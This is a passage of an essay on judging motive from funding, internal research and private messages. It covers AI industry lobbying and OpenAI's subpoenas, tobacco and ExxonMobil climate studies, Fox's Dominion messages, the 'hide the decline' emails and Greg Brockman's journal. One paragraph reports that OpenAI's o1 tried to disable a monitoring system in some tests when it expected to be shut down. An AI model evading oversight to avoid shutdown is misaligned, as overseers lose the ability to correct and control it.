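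The sums grew over the summer. According to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*, one of the three super PACs received nearly $10 million from Public First Action in a single reporting period. Another received $1 million from Dario Amodei personally. Employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave that PAC more than $2 million, so a donor listed as working at OpenAI can be supporting either side.

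Anthropic's gift shows that the company wanted AI safeguards on the political agenda. It could have wanted this because it feared its own products or because it hoped to burden smaller rivals with rules. The evidence does not prove that greed motivated either Brockman's donation or Amodei's, and any argument that infers greed from the first would apply equally to the second.

### OpenAI's search for its critics' funders

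OpenAI has tried to obtain funding records through the courts. During its lawsuit with Elon Musk, it sent subpoenas (legal demands for evidence) to small groups that had criticised its plan to become a for-profit company. Nathan Calvin of Encode said that a sheriff's deputy served him with one at his home. The subpoena covered Encode's backers, any contact with Musk, and Calvin's messages to lawmakers, students and former OpenAI employees about SB 53, California's AI transparency law. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project received a similar demand, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. Johnston wrote that he would have answered "man I wish" if the company had just asked whether Musk funded him.

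OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary said that the company wanted to know "who is really funding them" and whether those backers owned stakes in its competitors. Critics make the same accusation against AI skeptics, but here an AI company was making it against advocacy groups. The groups denied any ties to Musk or Meta. OpenAI was suspicious partly because the chair of another group, CANI, lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The elderly couple who owned it explained that the street used to be called Tesla Street, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. Investigators who are already looking for links to Musk will find many such coincidences, most of them meaningless.

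If OpenAI had found a large cheque from Musk, it would have shown that Musk was willing to pay for criticism of a rival. Calvin might still have written the same criticism for free, and he would have had good reason to accept money from anyone who wanted to help.

Calvin called the lawsuit a pretext for intimidating critics. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's strategy chief, answered that Encode had taken Musk's side in the case and that the questions were a normal part of litigation. The breadth of the demands supports Calvin's claim somewhat, since messages to students about a state law have little to do with whether Musk paid anyone, but lawyers often ask for more than they need. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, said publicly that the tactic "doesn't seem great", but added that Musk really was out to get the company.

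### What makes a payment more informative

A payment is better evidence of motive if we know what the recipient thought beforehand. In 1997 Philip Morris commissioned a consultant, Frank Sullivan, to review the causes of sudden infant death. *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review* (2005) describes two of his drafts, found in the industry's released files. In the first, he concluded that a parent's smoking raised the risk both before and after birth. Philip Morris executives sent comments and met with him. In the final version, he wrote that the effect of smoke after birth was "less well established".

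Selection by funders cannot explain the change, because Philip Morris had already picked Sullivan when he wrote the first draft. A shared outlook cannot explain it either. The drafts are therefore strong evidence that the funder caused the conclusion to change, but weaker evidence that Sullivan stopped writing what he believed. His new material included a small study that had found no link and an earlier review also funded by the industry. The executives may have persuaded him that these mattered, in which case he was sincere, though he had a financial interest.

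Few AI skeptics have left drafts in a public archive, but many have dated interviews and papers. These can show whether a skeptic's estimate of the danger fell soon after a company grant. Even if it did, a technical result published in the same months might explain the change better than the grant does.

The conditions attached to the money also matter. Barnes, Glantz and Hammond (2007), in *Environmental Tobacco Smoke*, describe a study of workplace smoke that the cigarette maker R.J. Reynolds originated and substantially controlled throughout. A company that controls the research can shape the findings whatever the scientists think. An unrestricted grant gives the company less power, but recipients can still learn which conclusions are welcome, even if the contract doesn't mention any. Winkle lost his funding after finding side effects, and colleagues who heard about it could have concluded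 that such findings were unwelcome. Comparing every grant a company renewed or cancelled with what each recipient had published would reveal such a pattern better than any single contract.

Accusers tend to value concealment most as a sign of motive, but its weight as evidence depends on what was normal at the time. About three quarters of the passive smoking reviews in Barnes and Bero's study did not disclose their funding, so nondisclosure alone barely distinguished one author from another. Donors to Public First Action may want anonymity for reasons unrelated to any doubt about the cause. A misleading disclosure is stronger evidence. Sullivan's published review acknowledged money from Philip Morris but did not mention that the company's executives had commented on the draft. If a letter turned up in which he asked to keep their role quiet, it would show that he expected readers to trust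 the review less if they knew, though he might still have thought it was correct.

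## Internal research compared with public statements

Frank Sullivan's drafts let a reader compare what he wrote before Philip Morris executives commented with what he published afterwards. Researchers can make a similar comparison for a whole organisation by collecting what its staff wrote privately about a question and what it told the public, sorting both sets of documents by one fixed scheme, and measuring the difference. If a company's scientists reported a danger that its advertisements called unproven, the company can't plead ignorance, but why it ran the advertisements is a separate and harder question.

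### How the ExxonMobil study worked

In 2015 journalists published internal papers showing that Exxon's scientists had discussed global warming since the late 1970s. ExxonMobil accused the journalists of cherry-picking, posted some of the papers itself and challenged people to read them all and judge for themselves. In response, Supran and Oreskes analysed 187 documents in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)* (2017). These included 36 "advertorials", paid advertisements laid out like opinion columns, which Mobil and later ExxonMobil ran in the *New York Times*.

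Supran and Oreskes classified each document by its position on whether global warming was real and caused by humans. They labelled it "acknowledge" if every relevant passage accepted this, "doubt" if every relevant passage questioned it, and "acknowledge and doubt" if it contained both kinds of passage. Many documents took no position. One researcher coded every document, and both separately coded a random sample of 36, agreeing on the overall label for 89% of them.

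| Type of document | Number | Taking a position | Acknowledging human-caused warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed publications | 72 | 47 | 39 (83%) |
| Internal papers | 32 | 20 | 16 (80%) |
| Other publications, such as speeches and conference papers | 47 | 35 | 23 (66%) |
| Advertorials | 36 | 26 | 3 (12%) |

Of the 26 advertorials that took a position, 21 expressed only doubt.

Supran and Oreskes used the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, to decide when doubt was no longer reasonable. The IPCC concluded in 1990 that warming was real and in 1995 that humans were contributing to it. The researchers therefore did not count doubts about whether warming was real against documents from 1990 or earlier, or doubts about its cause against documents from 1995 or earlier.

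The figure of 80% for internal papers depends heavily on this rule, because Exxon's staff wrote nearly all of them before the 1990 report. Without it, only 3 of 18 internal papers count as plain acknowledgement, while 11 are mixed and 4 express only doubt. In a 1982 briefing, for example, Exxon staff wrote that there was no unambiguous evidence that the earth was warming and that nobody was likely to detect a trend before 1995. They also estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would raise temperatures by about 1.3 to 3.1 °C. These statements are consistent, because the staff expected warming but thought it was too early to measure.

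"Exxon knew" is accurate if it means that the company's scientists expected fossil fuels to warm the planet, but not if it means that nobody inside the company expressed doubt. When the Harvard Gazette (2021) asked Supran whether there had never been any doubt within the company, he replied that there was never the "undue doubt" that it promoted in public. That answer is defensible only because "undue" allows for some internal doubt.

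Internal papers and advertorials also differed less clearly on whether warming would be serious. Of the 17 internal papers that took a position, 6 acknowledged harmful effects and 8 were mixed, while 13 of 21 advertorials expressed only doubt. Differences this large among the four types of document would arise by chance about 11% of the time, above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

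### The company's objections

ExxonMobil hired Kimberly Neuendorf, a communications professor at Cleveland State University, to review the study, and filed her critique in a Texas court in 2018. Legal Newsline's *Exxon-funded analysis criticizes study that claimed company misled public about climate change* describes her objections, including that the coders should not have known what the study was trying to find out. The coders were the investigators themselves, and Oreskes had tweeted in 2015 that "of course" Exxon had deliberately misled the public.

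This criticism is fair, and the 89% agreement doesn't answer it, because two people with the same bias can agree. But it would take a lot of bias to turn similar documents into shares of 83% and 12%, and other people can check the coding. According to Supran and Oreskes, the company has not disputed how they coded any of the documents. *Rhetoric and frame analysis of ExxonMobil's climate change communications* (Supran and Oreskes, 2021) later used software to compare the wording of 180 of the company's texts, and again found that the company stressed some terms and topics in public and avoided others. Software removes some of the coder's discretion, though it can't correct a biased selection of texts.

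Neuendorf also objected that coding the documents cannot reveal how they affected the public. She is right that the study did not measure whether the public was misled, if "misled" means that readers came to believe something false. The coding can still show that the advertisements were misleading, in the sense that they gave a different picture from the one the scientists had.

In 2020 Vijay Swarup, the company's vice president for research and development, published a comment in the journal that had printed the study. Inside Climate News, which had published some of the original papers and is itself a party to the dispute, summarises the comment in *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research* (2020). Swarup complained that the researchers had used a tiny share of Mobil's advertorials, and that the campaign group Greenpeace had selected the ones they used. Supran and Oreskes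 (2020), in *Reply to Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’*, answered that at most 4% of the advertorials took any position on global warming, so they needed only a small share.

In an addendum published the same month, Supran and Oreskes also enlarged the sample, screening 1,448 advertisements and finding 13 more from 1989 to 2004 that took a position on whether warming was real and human-caused. The share expressing only doubt fell from 81% to 72%, and the share acknowledging human-caused warming rose from 12% to 21%. The original sample had somewhat overstated the gap, but it remained large.

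The most important objection about motive is that Exxon and Mobil were separate companies until 1999. The internal papers were mostly Exxon's, while the advertorials published before the merger were Mobil's. If an Exxon scientist predicted warming in 1982 and Mobil questioned it in a 1997 advertisement, neither company had necessarily contradicted itself. Supran and Oreskes replied that the merged company inherited responsibility for both. That may settle who is responsible for the advertisements, but it doesn't show what people at Mobil knew when they placed them.

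The addendum contains a better answer. Of the 16 advertorials that took a position between 2000 and 2004, after the merger, 12 expressed only doubt. Supran and Oreskes also found that Mobil's own staff, in a 1983 status report, described the greenhouse effect, noted considerable uncertainty about its severity, and warned that public concern could lead to restrictions on fossil fuels. In the early 1990s, Mobil's foundation gave Columbia University $25,000 a year to improve a climate model. The benefits listed in an internal proposal included the chance for Mobil's scientists to get to know leading experts and for the company to take part in the debate over regulation.

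Each side also attacked the other's funding. Supran and Oreskes called Neuendorf's review an example of "experts for hire" and complained that Swarup had said ExxonMobil requested it without mentioning payment. Neuendorf had disclosed the payment at the start of her paper, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *New Study Undermines Accusation ExxonMobil Tried to Mislead Public on Climate Change*. Supran and Oreskes had disclosed money from the Rockefeller Family Fund. Neither side's funding affects the merit of the point about Mobil, which was strong enough that answering it took new archival evidence.

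### How accurate the company's forecasts were

*Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compared the company's projections with the temperatures that followed, whereas the 2017 study had compared words. It covered 16 projections from seven internal memos dated 1977 to 1985 and five peer-reviewed papers dated 1985 to 2003. Company scientists had produced 12 of the projections with their own models, usually alongside academics, and had taken the other four from outside research.

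A projection passed the test if the difference between the predicted and observed trends was within the margin of statistical error. Ten of the 16 passed, or 63%. Some documents gave several projections for different levels of emissions. When each graph or table is counted once, 10 of 12 passed, or 83%. Wide error bars make this test easier to pass, so Supran and colleagues also calculated a "skill score", which compares a projection's errors with the errors from assuming no warming. A perfect projection scores 100%. The company's own models averaged 72%. The projections that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

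Exxon had information about as good as anyone's. But nobody reading the 1982 briefing could know that its forecast would prove accurate, so its later accuracy does not show that a manager who distrusted it at the time was lying. How reliable the forecasts looked at the time is more relevant to what managers believed. In a 1982 memo, Exxon staff wrote that their results agreed with the scientific consensus and were subject to the same uncertainties.

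### From what a company knew to why it spoke

In 2000 Lee Raymond, ExxonMobil's chief executive, wrote that science could not yet confirm that fossil fuels had caused significant warming. Five years later he told a television interviewer that the science was not there to determine whether humans were responsible. By then the company's own researchers had been publishing papers in which they took human-caused warming for granted. To infer that Raymond spoke to protect oil sales, someone would also have to show that he had seen the contrary findings, believed them, and contradicted them for that reason.

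Senior managers had probably seen the basic findings. The scientist James Black presented them to Exxon's management committee in the late 1970s, and the 1982 briefing circulated widely among managers. A report with Raymond's notes in the margin would be much better evidence of what he knew than a briefing that went to a large group 18 years earlier.

It is harder to establish what managers believed. Black stressed the shortcomings of climate models before showing his results, so a manager could have left the room unconvinced. By 2000, after two IPCC reports, those shortcomings were a much weaker reason for doubt. But the large share of peer-reviewed papers that acknowledged warming is weak evidence of what executives believed, because one scientist, Haroon Kheshgi, co-authored 52 of the 72.

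In a 2002 document, someone at the company complained of the IPCC's "all-too-apparent bias" towards playing down scientific uncertainty. The complaint may reflect sincere doubt, or the writer may have been lobbying. Supran and Oreskes count the document among the internal papers, but they also cite it as an example of how the company used its scientific credentials with government officials. It would be good evidence of sincere doubt if one manager had written it privately to another.

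The evidence about why Exxon made public statements is stronger. In a 1980 communications plan, its staff wrote that the research mattered because future decisions about carbon dioxide could limit the burning of fossil fuels. They wanted to reach "opinion leaders who are not scientists". By 1988–89 the plan was to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science. Like Walker's petroleum plan ten years later, these documents are good evidence of a political purpose but not of disbelief.

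Many of the advertorials were one-sided in this way, presenting only the reasons for doubt when the evidence was mixed. An advocate can do that while believing every sentence. An advertisement that misused evidence is more telling. "Unsettled Science," which ran in 2000, included a graph of past temperatures in the Sargasso Sea, part of the North Atlantic. Lloyd Keigwin, who had produced the data, called this use of them "very misleading" because they did not represent the whole planet. If Kheshgi had warned the advertising staff about the graph before it ran, they would have known that it was misleading. Otherwise, they may have been careless.

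The most revealing pair of documents comes from Mobil. In 1995 a Mobil employee helped write a primer on climate science for the Global Climate Coalition, a lobbying group. The primer rejected the arguments of climate contrarians as unconvincing. In a newspaper advertisement two years later, Mobil said that "we still don't know what role man-made greenhouse gases might play". Because the two documents are from the same company, close in time and about nearly the same claim, changes in the science or Mobil's later merger with Exxon can't easily explain the difference. It would still help to know whether the people who approved the advertisement had read the primer.

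If a company's advertising conflicts with its internal research, the organisation cannot have been ignorant of what the research found. The conflict favours insincerity over sincere but self-interested belief only if the same people were responsible for both, or if those who wrote the advertisements accepted what the researchers had told them. Supran and Oreskes concluded that ExxonMobil's communications were misleading but said they could not judge whether the communications had broken any law, a question that New York and other states took to court.

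### Trying the same comparison on AI

Many AI skeptics have no internal research to compare with their public statements. Gary Marcus, for example, has no research department, and an investment firm may never have studied whether AI is dangerous. The method suits companies that build AI or sell the hardware for it, but even there it would need a large, reasonably complete set of internal papers rather than a handful of messages from a lawsuit.

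A bigger problem is deciding when doubt is unreasonable. Supran and Oreskes could use the dates on which the IPCC reached its conclusions, but no comparable body has settled how likely an AI catastrophe is. Coders would have to choose their own cut-off, and those who already thought the danger obvious would probably find much more dishonest doubt than those who did not.

In a hypothetical case, safety staff at a chip company put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2040 at 15%, and the chief executive tells a conference that the fear is baseless. The two positions conflict, but the staff's estimate depends on judgements about systems that nobody has built, and the chief executive could have read it carefully and thought it was nonsense. Many people know of Evan Hubinger's published estimate and disagree with it. Exxon's researchers, by contrast, were forecasting a physical quantity with established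 methods. Even there, the gap between internal research and public statements was least clear on how bad the effects would be, which is the question most like the dispute about AI.

The comparison is more useful for narrower claims. If an executive signed an internal test report describing a model's attempt to escape oversight, then said publicly that the company's models had never made such an attempt, there would be little room for honest disagreement. Companies have published at least some findings of this kind themselves. OpenAI reported that its o1 model tried to disable a monitoring system in 5% of tests in which it had reason to think it would be shut down for pursuing its goal. Exxon also published inconvenient research, in journals that few people read, so publication alone does not show that a company is being candid with the public.

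*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons for AI from the tobacco and oil industries. California's governor requested it in September 2024, the month he vetoed Senate Bill 1047. The report argues that tobacco companies could distort the public's understanding because they held private information about the risks, and that outside assessment of the oil industry's claims could have helped governments act earlier. For AI, it recommends public disclosure, whistleblower protection and third-party evaluation.

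Bommasani and colleagues say they do not mean to suggest that AI companies share the motives of the tobacco and oil companies. Their recommendations do not depend on such a comparison, because an outside evaluator can catch a false safety claim whether the company is lying, fooling itself or making an honest mistake. Their history of the oil industry is less careful. They call the companies' internal evidence "conclusive", although Exxon's early papers were full of caveats, and they write that ExxonMobil modelled warming "with 63%-83% accuracy". Those percentages are the share of projections that passed a test, not how accurate each projection was.

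### What AI companies tell the public and what they ask of lawmakers

The best-known gaps at AI companies are between their public warnings and their lobbying. In June 2023 TIME reported on a paper that OpenAI had sent the year before to European officials drafting the EU's AI Act. OpenAI argued that a general-purpose system such as GPT-3 was not in itself "high-risk", a label that would have brought stricter rules. By the time the story appeared, Sam Altman was travelling the world calling for AI regulation.

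The contrast was awkward for OpenAI, but the paper and the speeches were about different things. Someone could think that GPT-3 needed no special rules and that a far more capable successor would need them. The paper was also months older than the speeches. A closer comparison would be between Altman's public statements about the Act and what OpenAI's staff were asking for in Brussels that week.

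A similar dispute arose in September 2026. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that no lab had solved alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* set such warnings beside a complaint from New York state legislator Alex Bores that technology companies had long said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat bills in Massachusetts and other states that would have required outside audits.

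OpenAI told Axios that it was working on safeguards that governments did not yet require, including a formal policy for reporting serious incidents to the public. That does not answer Bores's complaint, because a company can volunteer one safeguard while fighting a law that would impose another. But his complaint is about regulation, while Pachocki's warning was about how dangerous AI might become. As with Leading the Future's donors, opposition to a law reveals little about how dangerous the company thinks AI is.

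Lobbyists choose arguments that they expect legislators to accept, so the lobbying may not reflect the company's real opinion, although some critics treat it that way because it is less public. A note from the policy team to OpenAI's executives, explaining why the company should oppose outside audits, would be better evidence of its reasons. If the team wrote that the audits would find problems the company already knew about, its public objections to the bill would look like a pretext, and its warnings about the technology would look more sincere.

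## Private emails, texts and diaries

A memo explaining why a company opposed a bill would not establish what any one person there believed. The best evidence of that is usually what the person wrote to a friend, to a close colleague or in a diary. An executive who calls AI safe at a conference wants the audience to agree, but has little to gain by pretending in a text to a sister. People seldom invent private admissions that would embarrass them if they became public, so such an admission is usually sincere.

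People joke in private messages, though, and exaggerate when they are angry. A skeptic who tells a frightened friend "you may well be right" may only mean to be kind, and an engineer who wants a job at a safety-minded lab may play up her fears to its founder. People writing diaries have no recipient to please, but they use them to try out thoughts they soon reject, and a politician who plans to publish a diary is writing for the public. Someone who expects a lawsuit may write an email mainly so that a judge will read it. It therefore matters what the writer wanted from the reader, and whether the writer told other people the same thing on other days.

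### What Fox's hosts wrote about the 2020 election

After Donald Trump lost the 2020 US presidential election, his lawyer Rudy Giuliani and the attorney Sidney Powell went on Fox programmes and accused the voting-machine maker Dominion of helping to steal it. They and other guests claimed that Dominion's software switched votes, that its owners had started out rigging elections in Venezuela, and that it paid kickbacks to officials. Dominion sued for $1.6 billion and obtained Fox staff's private messages through discovery. Many of those messages appear in *US Dominion, Inc. v. Fox News Network, LLC* (2023), the Delaware Superior Court's ruling on which parts of the case needed a jury.

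| Host | In private or under oath | On air |
|---|---|---|
| Tucker Carlson | Wrote that Powell "is lying" | Hosted Mike Lindell, a businessman who repeated the allegations |
| Sean Hannity | Testified that he had not believed Powell's story | Hosted Powell |
| Maria Bartiromo | Texted "This was fraud. No one can tell me differently" | Hosted Powell |
| Lou Dobbs | Testified that he still believed the election was stolen | Broadcast the allegations on successive days |
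| Jeanine Pirro | Wrote before the vote that she was expecting "massive fraud" | Broadcast the allegations, with Dominion's denial on screen for fifteen seconds |

The evidence about Carlson is strong because he told several people much the same thing and gave a reason. On 16 November a contact wrote that the White House considered the claims about Dominion debunked. Carlson asked "For sure?" and added that he had asked Powell for evidence and never heard back. The same day, according to the Associated Press (2023), he told a producer that Powell was lying about having evidence. Three days later he told another host, Laura Ingraham, that he had "caught her", and Ingraham replied that Powell was "a complete nut". None of them had an obvious reason to pretend to the others that they disbelieved the claims.

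Carlson expressed some of his disbelief publicly. On 19 November he told his viewers that Powell had never produced any evidence, although he did not call her a liar. The broadcast that Dominion sued over came two months later, when Lindell brought up voting machines on Carlson's programme. Carlson testified that he had expected Lindell to talk about being suspended from Twitter. But the notes for the show mentioned "new evidence" about the machines, so at least some of his staff had reason to expect the subject.

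Hannity's best-known words come from a deposition (sworn testimony before trial), not a private message. Axios' *Fox stars privately bashed election fraud claims the network pushed* (2023) quotes him as saying of Powell's story that he "did not believe it for one second". This is credible because it weakened his employer's defence, which would have been easier if its hosts had believed the claims. But in the court's longer quotation, Hannity goes on to say that he tried to listen, waited for proof and got his answer on 30 November. He may have thought the story false all along without quite ruling it out.

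The messages also show that people changed their minds. On 12 November, Ingraham's producer complained that he had told her many times the Dominion story was "bs" and that she still wanted to invite someone from an extremist message board to discuss it. A week later she was dismissing Powell. A reporter with only the first message would probably have concluded that Ingraham believed the story, and one with only the second would have thought she had never taken it seriously. Dominion did not sue over her programme.

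Dobbs called any day with Powell or Giuliani on the show "guaranteed gold". The remark suggests that ratings gave him a reason to keep inviting them, and perhaps a reason not to look too hard at what they said. It doesn't show that he disbelieved them, since a host can believe a story and also be delighted that it draws a crowd. Dobbs testified that he believed the election was stolen, and nothing in the ruling contradicts him.

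Not every message was meant literally. One of Dobbs's producers wrote that Powell was "doing lsd and cocaine and heroin and shrooms". This is decent evidence that the producer thought her claims were absurd, but no evidence that she used drugs.

### Why Fox broadcast the claims

Many viewers were furious that Fox had been the first network to call Arizona for Joe Biden. By 15 November its daytime audience had fallen by 34% and its evening audience by 37%. The daytime audience of Newsmax, a smaller competitor that was friendlier to Trump's claims, rose from 57,000 to 329,000. After a Fox reporter fact-checked one of Trump's tweets about Dominion, Carlson asked Hannity to get her fired, saying that she was "measurably hurting the company" and that the stock price was down.

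Senior people made similar remarks. Rupert Murdoch, the chairman of Fox's parent company, had asked "where's the evidence?" when a colleague sent him an article about election fraud. He later wrote that Trump's behaviour was making it harder to "straddle the issue". In January, after someone suggested the evening hosts announce that Biden had won, the network's chief executive, Suzanne Scott, wrote that they had to be careful about "pissing off the viewers". Murdoch testified that he could have told Scott or the hosts to stop putting Giuliani on the air, but didn't.

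These messages are good evidence that fear of losing viewers affected what Fox broadcast. Fox's lawyers replied that ratings did not drive revenue, most of which came from fees paid by television providers. That weakens the claim that the programmes earned much money directly, but Carlson and the executives evidently thought the audience mattered. Their concern also doesn't show which hosts believed the claims, because a network worried about losing viewers has reason to broadcast hosts who believe what they say as well as hosts who don't.

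### What the court decided, and what the settlement left open

Judge Eric Davis ruled on 31 March 2023 that Fox News had published the statements about Dominion and that they were false and defamatory. Just Security's *Fox News' Recent Setback Against Dominion Is a Major Victory* quotes his finding that it was "CRYSTAL clear" none of them was true. He left a jury to decide whether the people responsible had known the statements were false or had recklessly ignored the possibility.

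Dominion argued that people across Fox knew the claims were false. Fox's research department had concluded on 13 November that claims about Dominion switching votes were "100% false". Fox answered that it was not enough for someone in the company to know this, and offered evidence that Dobbs, Bartiromo, Pirro and others had believed the allegations or at least had not rejected them. Davis did not choose between these accounts. Just Security, whose commentary favours Dominion, wrote that "Fox News knew" the theories were false. The messages support that claim for Carlson and some executives, and Hannity's testimony supports it fairly well for him. The messages do not support it for Bartiromo, and her own text is evidence against it.

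Fox agreed to pay $787.5 million on 18 April, just before what Bloomberg Law's *Fox's $787.5 Million Settlement Doesn't End Its 2020 Liability* (2023) called a potentially embarrassing six-week trial, so the jury never heard the case. Fox acknowledged the court's rulings "finding certain claims about Dominion to be false" in a statement quoted by CNN (2023). Outside the courthouse, Dominion's chief executive said that Fox had admitted telling lies, but Good Morning America (2023) found no such admission beyond that statement. The statement concerns whether the claims were true, not whether anyone at Fox knew they were false. The size of the payment is not an admission either, because a company might pay heavily to keep its hosts from testifying.

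### "Hide the decline"

Fox's messages were fairly easy to understand because the writers used ordinary words and explained themselves. Scientists often do neither when they write to each other about their work. In November 2009 somebody posted more than 1,000 emails online that had been taken from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia, in England. In the most quoted one, written ten years earlier, Phil Jones, a senior scientist there, told colleagues that he had used "Mike's Nature trick" of adding real temperatures to several series, and in one case had done so "to hide the decline". The politician Sarah Palin wrote in the *Washington Post* that climate experts had manipulated data to hide a decline in global temperatures.

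Temperatures were not in decline when Jones wrote the email in November 1999, and 1998 had been the hottest year on record. He was preparing a graph of temperatures over the past thousand years for the cover of a World Meteorological Organization report. Thermometer records go back only about 150 years, so scientists estimate earlier temperatures from sources such as tree rings. At many northern sites, the density of the wood had followed the temperature closely until about 1960, then declined while thermometers showed warming. Keith Briffa, who had produced the tree-ring series, had described this problem in the journal *Nature* in 1998.

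"Mike" was the climate scientist Michael Mann, who had plotted thermometer readings alongside his own estimates in *Nature*, and "trick" meant a neat method. Jones went further than Mann by replacing Briffa's figures from 1961 onwards with thermometer readings, so that the tree-ring estimates and the measured temperatures formed one smooth line.

Several inquiries followed in 2010. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee accepted that Jones had not tried to mislead anyone, but criticised the unit for resisting requests for information. A panel chaired by Lord Oxburgh found no deliberate malpractice, though it thought the scientists should have worked more closely with professional statisticians. The fullest inquiry, led by the civil servant Sir Muir Russell, concluded that the scientists' rigour and honesty were not in doubt. But it judged the 1999 graph misleading because Jones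 had not explained that he had cut one series short and joined two kinds of data.

So the popular reading was wrong. Jones thought that the thermometers were right and that the tree rings had stopped tracking temperature, and he removed figures he sincerely regarded as an error. But the email did reveal a decision worth criticising, because removing the figures hid from readers of the graph a reason to question how reliable tree rings had been in earlier centuries.

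Other emails had less effect than their tone suggested. In 2004 Jones wrote that he and a colleague would keep two papers out of the next IPCC report, even if they had to redefine what counted as peer-reviewed literature. The finished report discussed both, though one was added only after reviewers complained that the drafts had left it out. The email is strong evidence that Jones despised the papers but much weaker evidence of what he was prepared to do about them.

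His request that Mann delete emails about the same report is harder to excuse as venting, because he was asking someone to act. Russell's team found evidence that staff might have deleted emails to keep them from future requests. Someone hiding fraud would want to do that, but so would someone tired of critics searching every message for a damaging phrase. The team did not need to know which motive applied to check whether the warming was real. They downloaded public temperature records and produced a similar global trend within two days.

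### Two readings of William Nierenberg

The climate emails misled people who read them quickly, but even historians who spend years on a person's papers can reach opposite conclusions. William Nierenberg, a physicist who directed the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, chaired the committee that wrote *Changing Climate*, a 1983 report on carbon dioxide for the US National Academy of Sciences. The committee expected the planet to warm but recommended more research instead of immediate cuts in emissions. A year later Nierenberg helped found the George C. Marshall Institute, a think tank that became a leading source of doubt about global warming.

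Oreskes, Conway and Shindell (2008), in *From Chicken Little to Dr. Pangloss*, argued that Nierenberg had played down the danger for political reasons. They relied heavily on comparisons between published documents. They used two expert assessments from 1979 as a baseline for what scientists already thought. They also compared the chapters of *Changing Climate* and found that its overall conclusions were closer to the economists' chapters than to the natural scientists'. The economists had treated warming largely as something future societies could adapt to. In the later book *Merchants of Doubt*, Oreskes and Conway added an archival document, the physicist Alvin Weinberg's scathing review of the report.

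Nierenberg's son Nicolas replied in 2010, with Walter and Victoria Tschinkel, in *Early Climate Change Consensus at the National Academy*. They relied more on records of how the Academy set up the committee and how its members divided the work and reached their conclusions over several years. In their account, the synthesis was a joint statement by the whole committee, not the chairman's private view. They also compared the report with other assessments from the period, whose writers expressed deep concern about carbon dioxide but did not recommend major policy changes.

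A son has an obvious interest in his father's reputation, but other historians can check the committee's records. The joint statement is serious evidence against the view that Nierenberg imposed his politics on the report. It is not conclusive, because a chairman can steer a discussion without anybody recording an objection, and busy members may sign a summary they would not have written themselves. Weinberg's review shows that one well-qualified reader thought the report was bad, but it doesn't establish Nierenberg's motives.

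The cautious language of 1983 looks like the start of a campaign if we read it knowing that Nierenberg went on to found the Marshall Institute. But a physicist who had honestly concluded in 1983 that there was time to wait might well have joined such an institute in 1984. Neither side relies on a letter in which Nierenberg admitted that he thought the danger was greater than his committee had reported. Without one, the papers are better evidence of how the committee worked than of what its chairman privately believed.

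### Greg Brockman's journal

The fullest private record to come out of an AI company is a journal that Greg Brockman kept while helping to found OpenAI. Brockman is now its president and one of the largest donors to Leading the Future. Elon Musk, another founder, gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, when it was a nonprofit. In 2024 he sued, alleging that Brockman and Sam Altman had betrayed its charitable mission in order to get rich. His lawyers obtained the journal through discovery.

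Two of the entries concern money. In one from 2017, Brockman asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" In another, quoted by Newsday, he wrote that perhaps they should "just flip to a for profit" and that making the money "sounds great and all". (People often write "sounds great and all" just before a "but", so the sentence that came next could matter a great deal.)

The entries about honesty date from 6 November 2017, when the founders were deciding whether to stay a nonprofit. Brockman wrote that they "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (A b-corp is a for-profit company with a declared public purpose.) He thought a conversion would mean a very nasty fight with Musk, and that Musk's story "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him". He also wrote that it would be wrong and "pretty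 morally bankrupt" to "steal the non-profit" from Musk by converting it without him.

In January 2026 OpenAI published longer extracts with a commentary, *The truth Elon left out* (2026). According to OpenAI, Musk had agreed earlier in 2017 that the next step should be a for-profit company, and the talks had failed because he wanted complete control. He then asked Brockman and the scientist Ilya Sutskever to "commit" to the nonprofit by giving him two more board seats and promising to stay for a time. Brockman was considering this proposal when he wrote the entry. OpenAI says that Brockman and Sutskever never accepted because they thought it would be deceptive to do so and then set up a for-profit anyway.

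The extracts support part of this account. In the sentence about a lie, Brockman was explaining why he should not give Musk an assurance, which is an odd thing to write if he was planning to deceive Musk. He then drafted a more cautious statement, in which they would admit to having concerns and wait to see how fundraising went. Musk's filing also left out the end of another sentence, in which Brockman expected Musk to complain that they had not been honest about still wanting a for-profit "just without him". The missing words show that the dispute was partly about who would be included, not only about whether OpenAI should make money.

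But the same notes contain material that is awkward for OpenAI. Brockman wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out", and the word "correctly" suggests that he thought Musk would have a fair complaint. OpenAI's commentary offers no other reading of that word. OpenAI also chose what to publish, and its extract has a gap in the middle. Readers could see that Musk's lawyers had selected passages. The full journal, which OpenAI's lawyers described as hundreds of pages of reflective writing, was under seal, so readers could not check whether OpenAI had selected more fairly.

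### How the judge and the press used the entries

On 15 January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss the fraud claims and sent them to trial. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) reports that she cited Brockman's notes alongside a September 2017 email in which board member Shivon Zilis told Musk that Brockman wanted to continue with the nonprofit structure. Brockman wrote the notes two months after the email, so he could have meant the assurance and then changed his mind. But the judge also cited assurances from late 2017 and early 2018 in her ruling, which make that explanation less likely.

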